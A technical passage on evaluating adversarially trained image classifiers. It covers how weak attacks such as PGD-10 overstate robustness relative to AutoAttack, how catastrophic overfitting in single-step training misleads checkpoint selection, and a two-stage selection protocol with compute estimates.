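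The attack's loss function is probably part of the reason MART looks too robust. Liu and colleagues' MART network looked about five points more robust under PGD with cross-entropy than under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the margin loss. The networks in the previous table instead look too robust under the margin loss, so no single loss is safe for comparing every training method.

**Easing the training attack.** Some methods stop each training attack soon after it first fools the network, which saves computation and usually raises accuracy on unaltered images. Pang and colleagues tested a version that allows a few extra steps after the first success and raises that allowance by one at two set epochs. They tried three schedules on each of two networks:

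| Network | Training attack | No attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Eased, three schedules | 85.67–86.56% | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% | 6.05–7.18 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Full | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 4.41 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Eased, three schedules | 88.25–88.81% | 55.49–56.41% | 49.44–50.19% | 5.87–6.60 |

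The full attack still ranks first under PGD-10 on both networks, but a developer who also cares about ordinary accuracy could easily choose badly. On the larger network, one schedule gained 2.74 points on unaltered images and appeared to lose only 0.19 points of robustness under PGD-10, but it lost 2.38 points under AutoAttack.

Choosing the schedule by PGD-10 accuracy also gave the wrong one on both networks. The chosen schedule's AutoAttack accuracy was 0.56 points below the best schedule's on ResNet-18 and 0.38 points below it on the larger network.

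Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class somewhat less than full probability. Pang and colleagues found that a moderate amount improved robustness by about 0.5 to 1 point, but they warned that it can mask gradients and needs careful testing. In their ResNet-18 results, the strongest smoothing (0.4) raised accuracy by 0.69 points over no smoothing under a 1,000-step PGD attack with cross-entropy, but lowered it by 0.10 points under the same attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose by 0.32 points. The two losses gave opposite results even with 1,000 steps, though the differences are small enough for chance to explain some of them.

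Many single-step methods add a penalty when the network's outputs differ between two versions of an image. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* explains why the choice of versions matters. If the penalty compares the original image with the attacked one, the network can reduce it by keeping its outputs stable under attack. If the penalty compares the attack's random starting point with the attacked image, it measures the change along the step that the attack takes. The network can then reduce the penalty by flattening the gradient at the starting point, which weakens the attack and makes the training examples easier.

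The paper calls this a masking feedback loop and reports that it destroyed the network's robustness. But one run in its tables, with the penalty anchored at the starting point, reached 49.85% under AutoAttack, close to the best single-step methods. The effect probably depends on the penalty's strength and the rest of the training setup.

Developers can sometimes anticipate such problems. Uesato and colleagues note that the gap between a model's measured and true robustness is much easier to reason about in advance than the robustness itself. They suggest asking whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had any. There is an obvious reason to doubt that it would when a network is trained on the margin loss and tested with a short attack on the same loss.

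### Reversals when everything else is equal

Pan and Yao designed their benchmark to remove the differences in architecture, data and training length that could explain some reversals between published models. They trained with 21 methods, using one architecture per dataset, 100 epochs and no extra images, and averaged three runs of each. These are four of the methods on CIFAR-10:

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Gap under PGD-10 (points) |
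|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIET (single-step) | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.70 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 4.56 |
| SSAT (single-step) | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 14.07 |
| PGD training | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 4.02 |

SSAT beats ordinary PGD training by 4.05 points under PGD-10 but loses to it by 6.00 points under AutoAttack. The standard deviations under AutoAttack were 1.55 points for SSAT and 0.08 for PGD training, so an unlucky run cannot explain the reversal. Running PGD for 50 steps instead of 10 increases SSAT's misleading lead to 5.15 points, because the extra steps find more adversarial examples on the PGD-trained network than on SSAT's.

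SSAT probably had the benefit of weight averaging in this comparison, while plain PGD training did not. Pan and Yao say that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD training both with and without it. SSAT scored below PGD training with weight averaging under every attack. It also scored below plain PGD training under every attack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the reversal appears on only one of the three datasets.

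Most of the other gaps are much more alike. For 19 of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 overstated accuracy by between 4.0 and 7.1 points. The two exceptions are SSAT and ELLE, whose average includes a collapsed run. Choosing among the other 19 by PGD-10 could therefore lose at most about three points. The actual loss was much smaller, as it was on the other datasets:

| Dataset | Highest under PGD-10 | Its AutoAttack accuracy | Highest under AutoAttack | Loss (points) |
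|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LIET | 49.99% | PGD training with weight averaging, 50.49% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | LIET | 26.64% | PGD training with weight averaging, 26.90% | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-UAP (single-step) | 18.90% | LIET, 19.88% | 0.98 |

PGD-10 chose a good method each time, though never the best. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging ranked only seventh under PGD-10 and eighth under PGD-50. Losing half a point matters little to someone who needs a reasonably robust network, but more to a researcher claiming an improvement of that size. In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported a method that beat LIET on CIFAR-10 by 0.46 points under AutoAttack. Under PGD-50, LIET would have beaten it by 1.34 points.

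On CIFAR-10, the three smallest gaps are for the two versions of PGD training and for Free-AT, which imitates a multi-step attack by reusing gradients. The PGD-trained networks' scores were inflated the least even though the selection attack was very similar to their training attack, so such similarity does not necessarily produce a larger gap. A plausible reason is that a multi-step training attack is harder for a network to defeat without becoming robust. But the pattern is much weaker on the other two datasets, so the number of attack steps used in training does not reliably predict the gap.

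These are also finished networks, each a checkpoint selected using PGD-10. SSAT's 38.33% is the accuracy of the selected checkpoints, and other epochs of the same runs may have been better.

### Choosing settings within one method

A weak attack can overstate one method's robustness more than another's, but this reverses their ranking only when the difference in overstatement is larger than the real difference in robustness. Rankings often stay correct when only ordinary training settings change. When Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay of a WideResNet-34-10 from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the gap between accuracy under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack widened from 3.02 points to 4.41. But accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 5.76 points, so the extra 1.39 points of overstatement did not change which setting ranked higher. Five levels of label smoothing on ResNet-18 ranked in the same order under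 both attacks. On the WideResNet, the level with the highest accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.29 points below the best under AutoAttack.

Weight decay can also reverse a ranking, independently of the attack. Rice et al. and Gowal et al. disagreed about whether TRADES beats plain adversarial training, and Pang et al. trace the disagreement to weight decay. Rice et al. used 0.0005 for plain adversarial training and 0.0002 for TRADES, while Gowal et al. used 0.0005 for both. The original TRADES paper used 0.0002 for both.

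Pang and colleagues' own networks reproduce all three results:

| Weight decay, plain / TRADES | PGD-10, plain / TRADES | AutoAttack, plain / TRADES | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 / 0.0002 | 52.08% / 54.60% | 48.72% / 50.94% | TRADES |
| 0.0005 / 0.0002 | 56.60% / 54.60% | 52.19% / 50.94% | Plain |
| 0.0005 / 0.0005 | 56.60% / 57.41% | 52.19% / 53.83% | TRADES |

PGD-10 and AutoAttack rank the methods in the same order in every row. The choice of test attack therefore matters less to this dispute than the near-tie Gowal and colleagues found under PGD-40 suggests, although it affects the size of the lead. A developer who sees a surprising ranking should check that the competing methods were tuned equally well before blaming a weak attack.

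Weak attacks can also be good enough for comparing broad groups of models, as Hesse and colleagues found with FGSM and PGD. Most of their networks had no adversarial training, so training did little to make them resist PGD in particular.

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) reports the largest experiment on searching for settings with weaker attacks. The experiment changed the attack used in training and tested whether training with a short attack could predict which settings would work best with PGD-20. It varied up to nine hyperparameters (settings fixed before training), including the learning rate, the batch size and the share of adversarial examples in each batch. It covered 19,208 configurations on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and took about 50,000 GPU hours.

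For each group of settings, Mendes and colleagues correlated the error after training with PGD-20 with the error after training with FGSM, PGD-5 or PGD-10. On ImageNet, the correlation was above 0.95 for all three. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it stayed above 0.8 for PGD-5 and PGD-10 and was usually above 0.9. For FGSM, it was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 but fell to 0.53 on SVHN at a budget of 8/255. They expected FGSM to do worse at larger budgets, where single-step training is more likely to fail suddenly.

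Compared with PGD-20, FGSM cut training time on ImageNet by a median of 54%, PGD-5 by 42% and PGD-10 by 28%. Mendes and colleagues then let an automatic search choose the number of epochs and attack steps for each trial, using low-compute trials to decide which settings to train fully. On SVHN, this search found an equally good configuration 2.1 times faster than a search that could only vary the epochs. It was 1.28 times faster on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it took 22 hours instead of 32. Varying only the attack steps worked worse than varying only the epochs.

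A high correlation over thousands of configurations does not guarantee a good choice among the best few, because much of it can come from separating bad settings from reasonable ones. The loss from selection depends only on how much worse the chosen configuration is than the best one. Mendes and colleagues also did not check their results with AutoAttack, so a setting that masked gradients could have looked good both in the short trials and after full training.

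## When the validation attack keeps a collapsed checkpoint

For most of the training methods compared so far, a weak attack overstated robustness by similar amounts. But during one run of single-step adversarial training, the overstatement can jump from 3 points to 87 in one epoch. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks but still resists the one-step attack used in training. If the validation attack is too weak, the collapsed checkpoint gets the highest score.

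### How single-step training goes wrong

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, discovered and named the failure. They wanted to replace PGD in adversarial training with a single FGSM step, which cut training on CIFAR-10 from 69 minutes to 12. They then tested the networks at 8/255 with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Checkpoint | No attack | PGD |
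|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | Last | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the original image | Stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | Last | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | Last | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | Stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| PGD-7 | Last | 82.46% | 50.69% |

To stop in time, they ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of 128 training images after each epoch. This small sample gives a noisy estimate of robust accuracy, but a fall to zero is easy to see. Stopping early only partly rescued the runs, because the checkpoints from before the collapse had trained for less time and were about 15 points less accurate on unaltered images.

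The check can use training images because a collapsed network fails on those too. In robust overfitting, by contrast, accuracy under attack keeps improving on training images and declines slowly on unseen ones. For this reason, *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines the sudden collapse as overfitting to a weak attack, not to the training data. The two problems also need separate remedies. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) added a penalty that prevented the collapse for up to 200 epochs, but robustness on test images still declined slightly when they trained for more than 30 epochs.

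The collapse is possible because single-step training computes the loss at only one point per image. The network learns to classify the image correctly after a full-sized step, but the loss does not penalise mistakes at smaller steps in the same direction. The one-dimensional example in which FGSM overshot shows the same pattern, with a margin that is positive at the original input and at the full step but negative in between.

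Kim, Lee and Lee looked for such intervals by testing 100 points along each FGSM step (*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, 2021). In one CIFAR-10 run, the intervals appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 fell sharply. They disappeared at epoch 45 and robustness returned, but the network collapsed again at about epoch 72 and never recovered. Networks trained with two-step PGD or TRADES had no such intervals.

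The loss surface also bends sharply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

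A random start raises the perturbation budget at which training collapses but does not prevent the collapse. With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could train at budgets up to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at larger budgets.

Researchers still disagree about why the network does this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the FGSM changes contain class-specific patterns, which the network learns to recognise instead of the object. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, combined with an l-infinity budget that lets every pixel change by the full amount.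 They saw the collapse mainly under l-infinity training, not l-2. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* offers an explanation based on how quickly certain second derivatives of the loss grow, and calls the cause of the sudden collapse poorly understood.

### Which checkpoint each attack would keep

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan tracked the collapse at much finer intervals than an epoch. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint with the next one:

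| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later | Checkpoint it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% | Collapsed |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | Healthy |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 | Healthy |

Selecting with FGSM or PGD-3 would also have kept the collapsed network, because accuracy under both attacks rose after the collapse, reaching 86% under PGD-3. A developer who used PGD-3 to choose between these two checkpoints would have lost 33 points of PGD-10 accuracy.

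Accuracy under attack should never be higher than accuracy on unaltered images, because leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget. If it is higher, the attack is making some images easier to classify, and the developer should distrust the score.

The training loss is not a useful warning of collapse either. Pan mixed the current weights with a running average of earlier weights in different proportions. On the paths that ended in a collapsed network, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Minimizing the loss would therefore do almost nothing to move the weights back.

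The cosine fell before robustness did, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. An epoch had about 383 batches, so a check at the end of each epoch could miss this warning. Missing it matters more for preventing the collapse than for selecting a checkpoint, since a developer who saves and tests a checkpoint every epoch already has a healthy one from before the collapse.

PGD-10 may still overstate how robust a collapsed checkpoint is. One of Zhao and colleagues' networks ended training with 11.40% accuracy under PGD-10, 3.74% under PGD-50 and 0.08% under AutoAttack. Selecting by PGD-10 still led to the right choice, because an earlier checkpoint had 23.09% accuracy under PGD-10 and 18.78% under AutoAttack. But that checkpoint classified only 30.83% of unaltered images correctly, so the run had no good checkpoint to select.

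### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan also saved a running average of the weights at each checkpoint, and the averaged model's PGD-10 accuracy stayed at 44–46% throughout the collapse. With τ = 0.9995, the last 100 updates contribute only about 5% of the average, so it still consisted almost entirely of weights from before the collapse.

This suggested a way to rescue a run instead of just picking an earlier checkpoint:

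1. Update the average after every batch, as in ordinary weight averaging.
2. After each epoch, measure the current weights' PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images.
3. If it is more than 8 points below the best so far, replace the current weights with the average and continue training.
4. Leave at least three epochs between resets, and allow no more than five.

The reset needs no extra attacks if the developer already runs PGD-10 for selection. The 8-point threshold came from earlier runs. Over 600 healthy epochs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of every collapse lowered it by at least 9.6 points.

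Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. The four runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. But only one of them ever triggered a reset, so the other three may have avoided collapse by chance.

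Pan got better evidence by continuing a single run with two different thresholds. The two versions were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of 8 points, the reset came after the first bad epoch, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, and the network finished with 7.94%. By then, the two bad epochs made up to about a third of the average, compared with about a sixth after one.

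The reset works only while the average is robust. When Pan applied it to plain FGSM training, the average drifted along with the weights, and the result was 38.34%. The average also collapsed, after a delay, in all 9 collapsed CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could examine, but in only 4 of 11 on CIFAR-10. The method also depends on PGD-10, because the reset happens only after the validation score falls.

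### Two collapsed checkpoints that PGD-10 kept

In two of Pan's runs, PGD-10 gave a collapsed checkpoint a good score:

| | Run with unlimited resets | Run without resets |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, validation images | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| Cosine between the single-step attack and PGD | 0.055 | 0.854 |
| PGD-50, test images | Not listed | 25.6% |
| AutoAttack | 7.5% | 7.6% |

The first network came from an experiment that removed the limit of five resets from a run that had proved especially prone to collapse. The paper's two accounts of this experiment differ slightly, as a results table lists 15.14% under AutoAttack for the run without the limit. Both figures are far below 43.2%.

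The direction of the attack exposed this checkpoint. If $\delta_1$ is the change made by the single-step attack and $\delta_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ the change made by PGD, the cosine is

$$\cos=\frac{\delta_1\cdot\delta_{\mathrm{PGD}}}{\lVert\delta_1\rVert_2\,\lVert\delta_{\mathrm{PGD}}\rVert_2}.$$

Pan suggests multiplying the validation score by this cosine. The collapsed checkpoint's score then falls from 43.2 to 2.4. The healthy FGSM checkpoint tracked earlier, with 44% accuracy and a cosine of 0.82, would score 36. This adds little computation, because PGD-10 already takes ten gradient steps per image and the single-step attack adds one.

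The size of an attack's changes to the input can also reveal a collapse. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a two-step attack that fooled a network only 16% of the time. The attack's changes still became clearly smaller as the network collapsed, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that small steps succeed where the full step fails.

Neither PGD-10 nor the cosine gave any warning in the second run. Validation accuracy stayed high until the end of training, so a reset triggered by that score would not have helped. Pan concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution and that no measurement on validation images could have detected the failure.

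The 59.2% figure comes from ten attack steps on validation images and the 25.6% figure from 50 steps on test images, so the drop could come from the change in attack, the change in data, or both. A PGD-10 result on test images would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one for this run.

It would also be surprising if the model had memorised the validation images, because the protocol kept all 1,000 out of training. Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints should inflate the validation score by only a point or two. A larger effect would probably require a leak, such as validation images ending up in the training set by mistake. Near-perfect accuracy on unaltered validation images would point to a leak, but the paper does not report that figure. Accuracy on unaltered test images was 92.6%.

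Misleading gradients explain part of the failure. On the same test images, accuracy was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack, so even with 50 steps PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 18% of the images. PGD-10 may have missed many more. The healthy cosine does not rule this out, because it shows only that the two attacks moved in similar directions, which could both have been bad.

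It is less clear whether the number of steps explains the other 34 points. Going from 10 steps to 50 lowered accuracy by only about 8 points on Zhao and colleagues' collapsed network, so a difference between the two sets of images remains a possible explanation. Running AutoAttack on the validation images would test the claim that those images could not reveal the collapse. Pan ran it on 500 validation images for one collapsed network, but reported only how the images ranked by difficulty, not the network's accuracy.

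### Why every seed should be reported

Another collapsed network shows that PGD-10 can fail this badly when the images stay the same. It was trained with ELLE, a single-step method that encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image. Pan and Yao published only the mean and standard deviation of ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs, which suggest that one run collapsed and the other two did not.

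If the two healthy runs were almost equal, the gap between them and the third is √3 times the standard deviation. Under AutoAttack this is 25.27 × √3, or about 44 points. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Test | Mean | Standard deviation | Two healthy runs, estimated | Collapsed run, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.78% | 8.82 | 73% | 88% |
| PGD-10 | 50.74% | 3.46 | 53% | 47% |
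| PGD-50 | 47.19% | 8.82 | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 32.46% | 25.27 | 47% | 3% |

By these estimates, PGD-10 overstated the collapsed network's robustness by about 43 points on test images alone. This makes it more plausible that misleading gradients explain much of Pan's second case, although ELLE is a different method.

None of the three networks scored close to the 32.46% average. A developer who trains with ELLE is likely to get either a fairly robust network or a nearly useless one, and PGD-10 would barely show the difference. Reporting the result for each seed shows how robust the method is when it works and how often it fails, whereas the best seed alone would hide the collapse and the mean alone would make ELLE look consistently mediocre.

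Three seeds are too few to rule out occasional collapse. A method that collapses in a third of its runs has a 30% chance of producing three healthy runs. Even Pan's four runs without a collapse are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new run is healthy because earlier runs of the same method were, and has to test the network that will be used.

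## Selecting a checkpoint in two stages

PGD-10 usually finds a good epoch, but it sometimes keeps a collapsed network, and the developer may have deleted the better checkpoints by the time the reporting attack exposes the mistake. Running AutoAttack at every epoch would prevent this but takes far too much computation. A compromise is to let PGD-10 narrow a hundred checkpoints down to about five, and then choose among those five with a stronger attack:

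1. Before training, fix the threat model, the attacks and the selection rule. Set aside two validation sets, A and B, of perhaps 1,000 images each.
2. After every epoch, run PGD-10 on set A. Save the current weights and their running average.
3. Shortlist about five checkpoints.
4. Re-test the shortlist on set B with a stronger attack that uses a different loss. Keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy.
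5. Run the reporting attack once, on the test set, against that checkpoint.

### Why each step is there

A developer who fixes the selection rule in advance cannot later choose a rule because it favours a particular method. The choice of rule affects results. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) selects checkpoints by the mean of two scores, the average robust accuracy over all classes and the robust accuracy of the worst class, because the worst-class accuracy keeps fluctuating after the average has stabilised. The paper applies this rule to every method it compares, and notes that the older methods' results may therefore differ slightly from the published ones.

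The shortlisted checkpoints did well on set A partly by luck, and they would benefit from the same luck if re-tested on the same images, so the re-test uses set B. Set B also guards against the possibility that set A leaked into the training data. Two sets of 1,000 images use 4% of CIFAR-10's training set. Addepalli and colleagues balance their validation images equally across the classes, which is sensible for sets this small. A developer who cannot spare the images can re-test on set A, which still helps against misleading gradients.

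The re-test needs a different loss because when an attack fails on a network, another attack with the same loss will probably fail for the same reason. Brooks and colleagues ran into this problem when both of their selection attacks maximised cross-entropy, and they kept a network with almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein's results for 25 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 suggest selecting checkpoints by Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss rather than with cross-entropy. Choosing the most robust network by Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have selected one with 89.48% accuracy under that attack but 0% under AutoAttack. The targeted attack and AutoAttack rank the same network first. Accuracy under the targeted attack was within 0.3 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack for 19 of the networks and at most 4.26 points higher for the rest. Some of this agreement is expected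 because AutoAttack includes the targeted attack.

A practical re-test therefore uses the first two attacks in AutoAttack, which together take up to 1,000 steps per image. Chao Pan used this pair during development in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, and the full suite changed the results by at most 0.02 points. On MNIST, the re-test should also include Square Attack, which was often the strongest attack there.

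### Building the shortlist

The obvious shortlist is the five highest PGD-10 scores. After a collapse that PGD-10 cannot see, all five may come from the collapsed stretch, and the re-test can then only pick the least bad of them. A safer shortlist contains:

- the highest scorers, but no more than two from any one stretch of training,
- the last checkpoint before any sudden change in accuracy, with or without an attack, and
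- the averaged weights from around the best epoch before that change.

The final checkpoint is also worth including as a candidate if the run used many generated images, because Wang and colleagues found that the best model in such runs came at the end of training.

Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using statistics recorded during training. These statistics may not fit averaged weights. In Pan's study of the collapse, averaged weights scored no better than chance until Pan recomputed the statistics on 4,096 training images.

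A checkpoint from before a collapse may be robust but undertrained. If the collapse came early, the developer should probably fix the training method and start again.

### Signs that call for a stronger attack at once

A stronger attack is justified before training ends if PGD-10 accuracy falls by more than about 8 points, the threshold that Pan used for resets. It is also justified if accuracy under attack exceeds accuracy on unaltered images, or if a single-step attack points in a very different direction from PGD.

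A jump in accuracy on unaltered test images can be a sign of collapse, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like an improvement. In Pan's four runs without resets, the two networks that collapsed had 92–93% accuracy on these images, compared with 79–80% for the two that did not.

The attack may also start correcting the network's mistakes. Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, trained a ResNet-18 with single-step attacks from random starts and tracked each training image. When the network collapsed at epoch 91, the attack caused it to correctly classify most of the images it had misclassified. Evaluation code often skips images that are already misclassified, so a developer has to attack those as well to detect this change.

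A black-box attack that beats the white-box ones is a further sign, but there is no agreed threshold for the gap. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, which means at least three images out of 1,000. Croce and colleagues added this check after the failure on Xiao and colleagues' network. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, sets its threshold at 0.15. If that means 15 points of accuracy, it would have missed Xiao and colleagues' network, where Square Attack led by about 12.

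A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is not a useful sign of collapse, because Pan saw gaps of 15 points in healthy runs. Pan also tried to predict collapses from the variance and autocorrelation of the scores at each epoch, but these gave a warning in only 3 of 11 cases.

When a sign appears, the developer can run the re-test attack on 100 images for the suspicious checkpoint and the one before it. That takes at most 200,000 gradient steps, the same number as 20 epochs of PGD-10 validation on 1,000 images. A sample of 100 is too small to compare two healthy networks but large enough to reveal a fall in robust accuracy from 45% to 8%.

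### An invented example

Suppose a single-step training run collapses at epoch 61 in a way that PGD-10 does not detect. The accuracies below are invented. The last column shows the consequences, but a real developer would run AutoAttack on the test set only for the chosen checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | No attack, set A | PGD-10, set A | Targeted Auto-PGD, set B | AutoAttack, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
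| Epoch 52 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 46.3% | 45.9% |
| Epoch 60 | 80.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% | 46.7% |
| Epoch 60, averaged weights | 81.0% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Epoch 68 | 88.7% | 53.8% | Not re-tested | 9.3% |
| Epoch 74 | 89.4% | 54.6% | 9.8% | 8.1% |
| Epoch 79 | 89.2% | 54.1% | 10.4% | 7.9% |

Selecting by PGD-10 accuracy alone would keep epoch 74. Selecting by the re-test keeps the averaged weights from epoch 60, which are 40.3 points more robust under AutoAttack. Epoch 60 is on the shortlist because ordinary accuracy jumps eight points after it. If the shortlist had been the three checkpoints with the highest PGD-10 scores, the developer would have re-tested only collapsed networks and lost at least 39.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

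The re-test also reverses the order of epochs 52 and 60, but a 0.8-point difference on 1,000 images could easily be chance. The developer should set a rule for near-ties in advance, such as attacking more images or preferring averaged weights.

### The compute budget

The attacks need the following computation for 100 epochs and 1,000 images in each validation set. As before, one gradient step counts as two forward passes.

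| Plan | Gradient steps | Square Attack queries | Total in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 at every epoch | 1 million | None | 2 million |
| Re-test of five checkpoints, 1,000 steps per image | Up to 5 million | None | Up to 10 million |
| AutoAttack at every epoch | Up to 190 million | Up to 500 million | Up to 880 million |

The two stages together take at most 12 million forward passes, about a seventieth of the maximum for running AutoAttack at every epoch. The re-test usually takes far fewer passes than its maximum because it stops attacking an image once one attack succeeds. Training with PGD-10 on the remaining 48,000 images takes 48 million attack steps, and selection adds at most an eighth to that number.

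Choosing one model from 20 training runs takes 20 times as many PGD-10 validation steps as choosing from one run, but the developer still only has to re-test one shortlist of five. Comparing training methods requires a separate shortlist for each method. Otherwise, checkpoints from a method whose gradients cause PGD-10 to overestimate robustness could take all five places.

Someone with less compute can shorten the re-test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reduced AutoAttack that omits FAB, takes 40 steps instead of 100 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. This difference hardly affects selection if it is similar for every checkpoint, but using fewer images also makes the comparison noisier.

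### Cross-entropy or margin, restarts or steps

The developer should normally use the margin loss for the test at every epoch, but use cross-entropy if the network was trained against the margin loss. A developer who is unsure can alternate between the two losses on a few early checkpoints and see which gives lower accuracy.

A better loss is also worth more than extra steps or restarts. Addepalli and colleagues ran a long list of attacks on one of their CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. GAMA, the single gradient attack mentioned earlier, uses a loss based on the margin between class probabilities:

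| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |
| PGD | 50 | 1,000 | 55.37% |
| GAMA | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
| AutoAttack | – | – | 50.88% |

PGD with 1,000 restarts used up to 50,000 steps per image, yet accuracy under it was still four points higher than under 100 steps of GAMA. This result comes from one network with reliable gradients, and restarts help more when gradients are misleading. But for a fixed total number of steps, the developer should normally choose the loss first, then give each run enough steps to converge, and use only the remaining steps for restarts.

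### Weighing clean accuracy against robust accuracy

The most robust checkpoint may not be the most useful one if it makes more mistakes on unaltered images. Let $C$ be clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) and $R$ be accuracy under attack. Researchers combine $C$ and $R$ in at least three ways.

*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (2023) averages clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ equally, $(C+R)/2$. A network with no robustness can still score surprisingly well on this measure. An ordinary network with 93.35% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack scores 46.68%, while an adversarially trained one with 83.87% and 43.43% scores 63.65%.

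The harmonic mean,

$$H=\frac{2CR}{C+R},$$

gives the ordinary network zero and the adversarially trained one 57.2%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) prefers it for this reason, since it penalises models that give up robustness for clean accuracy. Near any point, one point of robust accuracy is worth $(C/R)^2$ points of clean accuracy. With 80% clean and 50% robust accuracy, that is 2.56 points.

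The two averages can rank real networks differently. One example is Pang and colleagues' larger network, trained either with the full attack or with the eased schedule that gave the highest clean accuracy. The equal-weight average is slightly higher for the eased version (69.3% against 69.1%), but the harmonic mean is higher for the full-attack version (65.0% against 63.8%).

The third way is to fix one quantity and compare the other. Addepalli and colleagues tuned each competing CIFAR-10 method to about 80% clean accuracy before comparing robustness. This is easier to interpret than an average, and it suits a developer who knows the minimum clean accuracy the application needs.

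Any selection rule should use the accuracy from the re-test. Combining clean accuracy with a misleading PGD-10 score can make the selection worse, because clean accuracy often rises during a collapse. In the invented example, epoch 74 leads the averaged weights by 2.5 points under PGD-10 alone, but by 4.4 points under the harmonic mean of clean and PGD-10 accuracy.

### Does selecting with the reporting attack overfit to it?

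Overfitting to the test images is a different problem from overfitting to the attack. Selecting a checkpoint on the test images inflates the reported accuracy whichever attack the developer uses, and separate validation images prevent this. Selecting with AutoAttack, or part of it, may look like cheating when AutoAttack also produces the final figure, but that view confuses the two problems.

Overfitting to the attack is a smaller risk. Selection among five checkpoints may favour one on which AutoAttack happens to fail, and the final test would then repeat the failure. Selecting with a weaker attack does not solve this, because a weaker attack usually fails more often and by amounts that vary more between checkpoints. Choosing among five checkpoints also gives much less opportunity to overfit than training, where the weights change thousands of times in response to the training attack.

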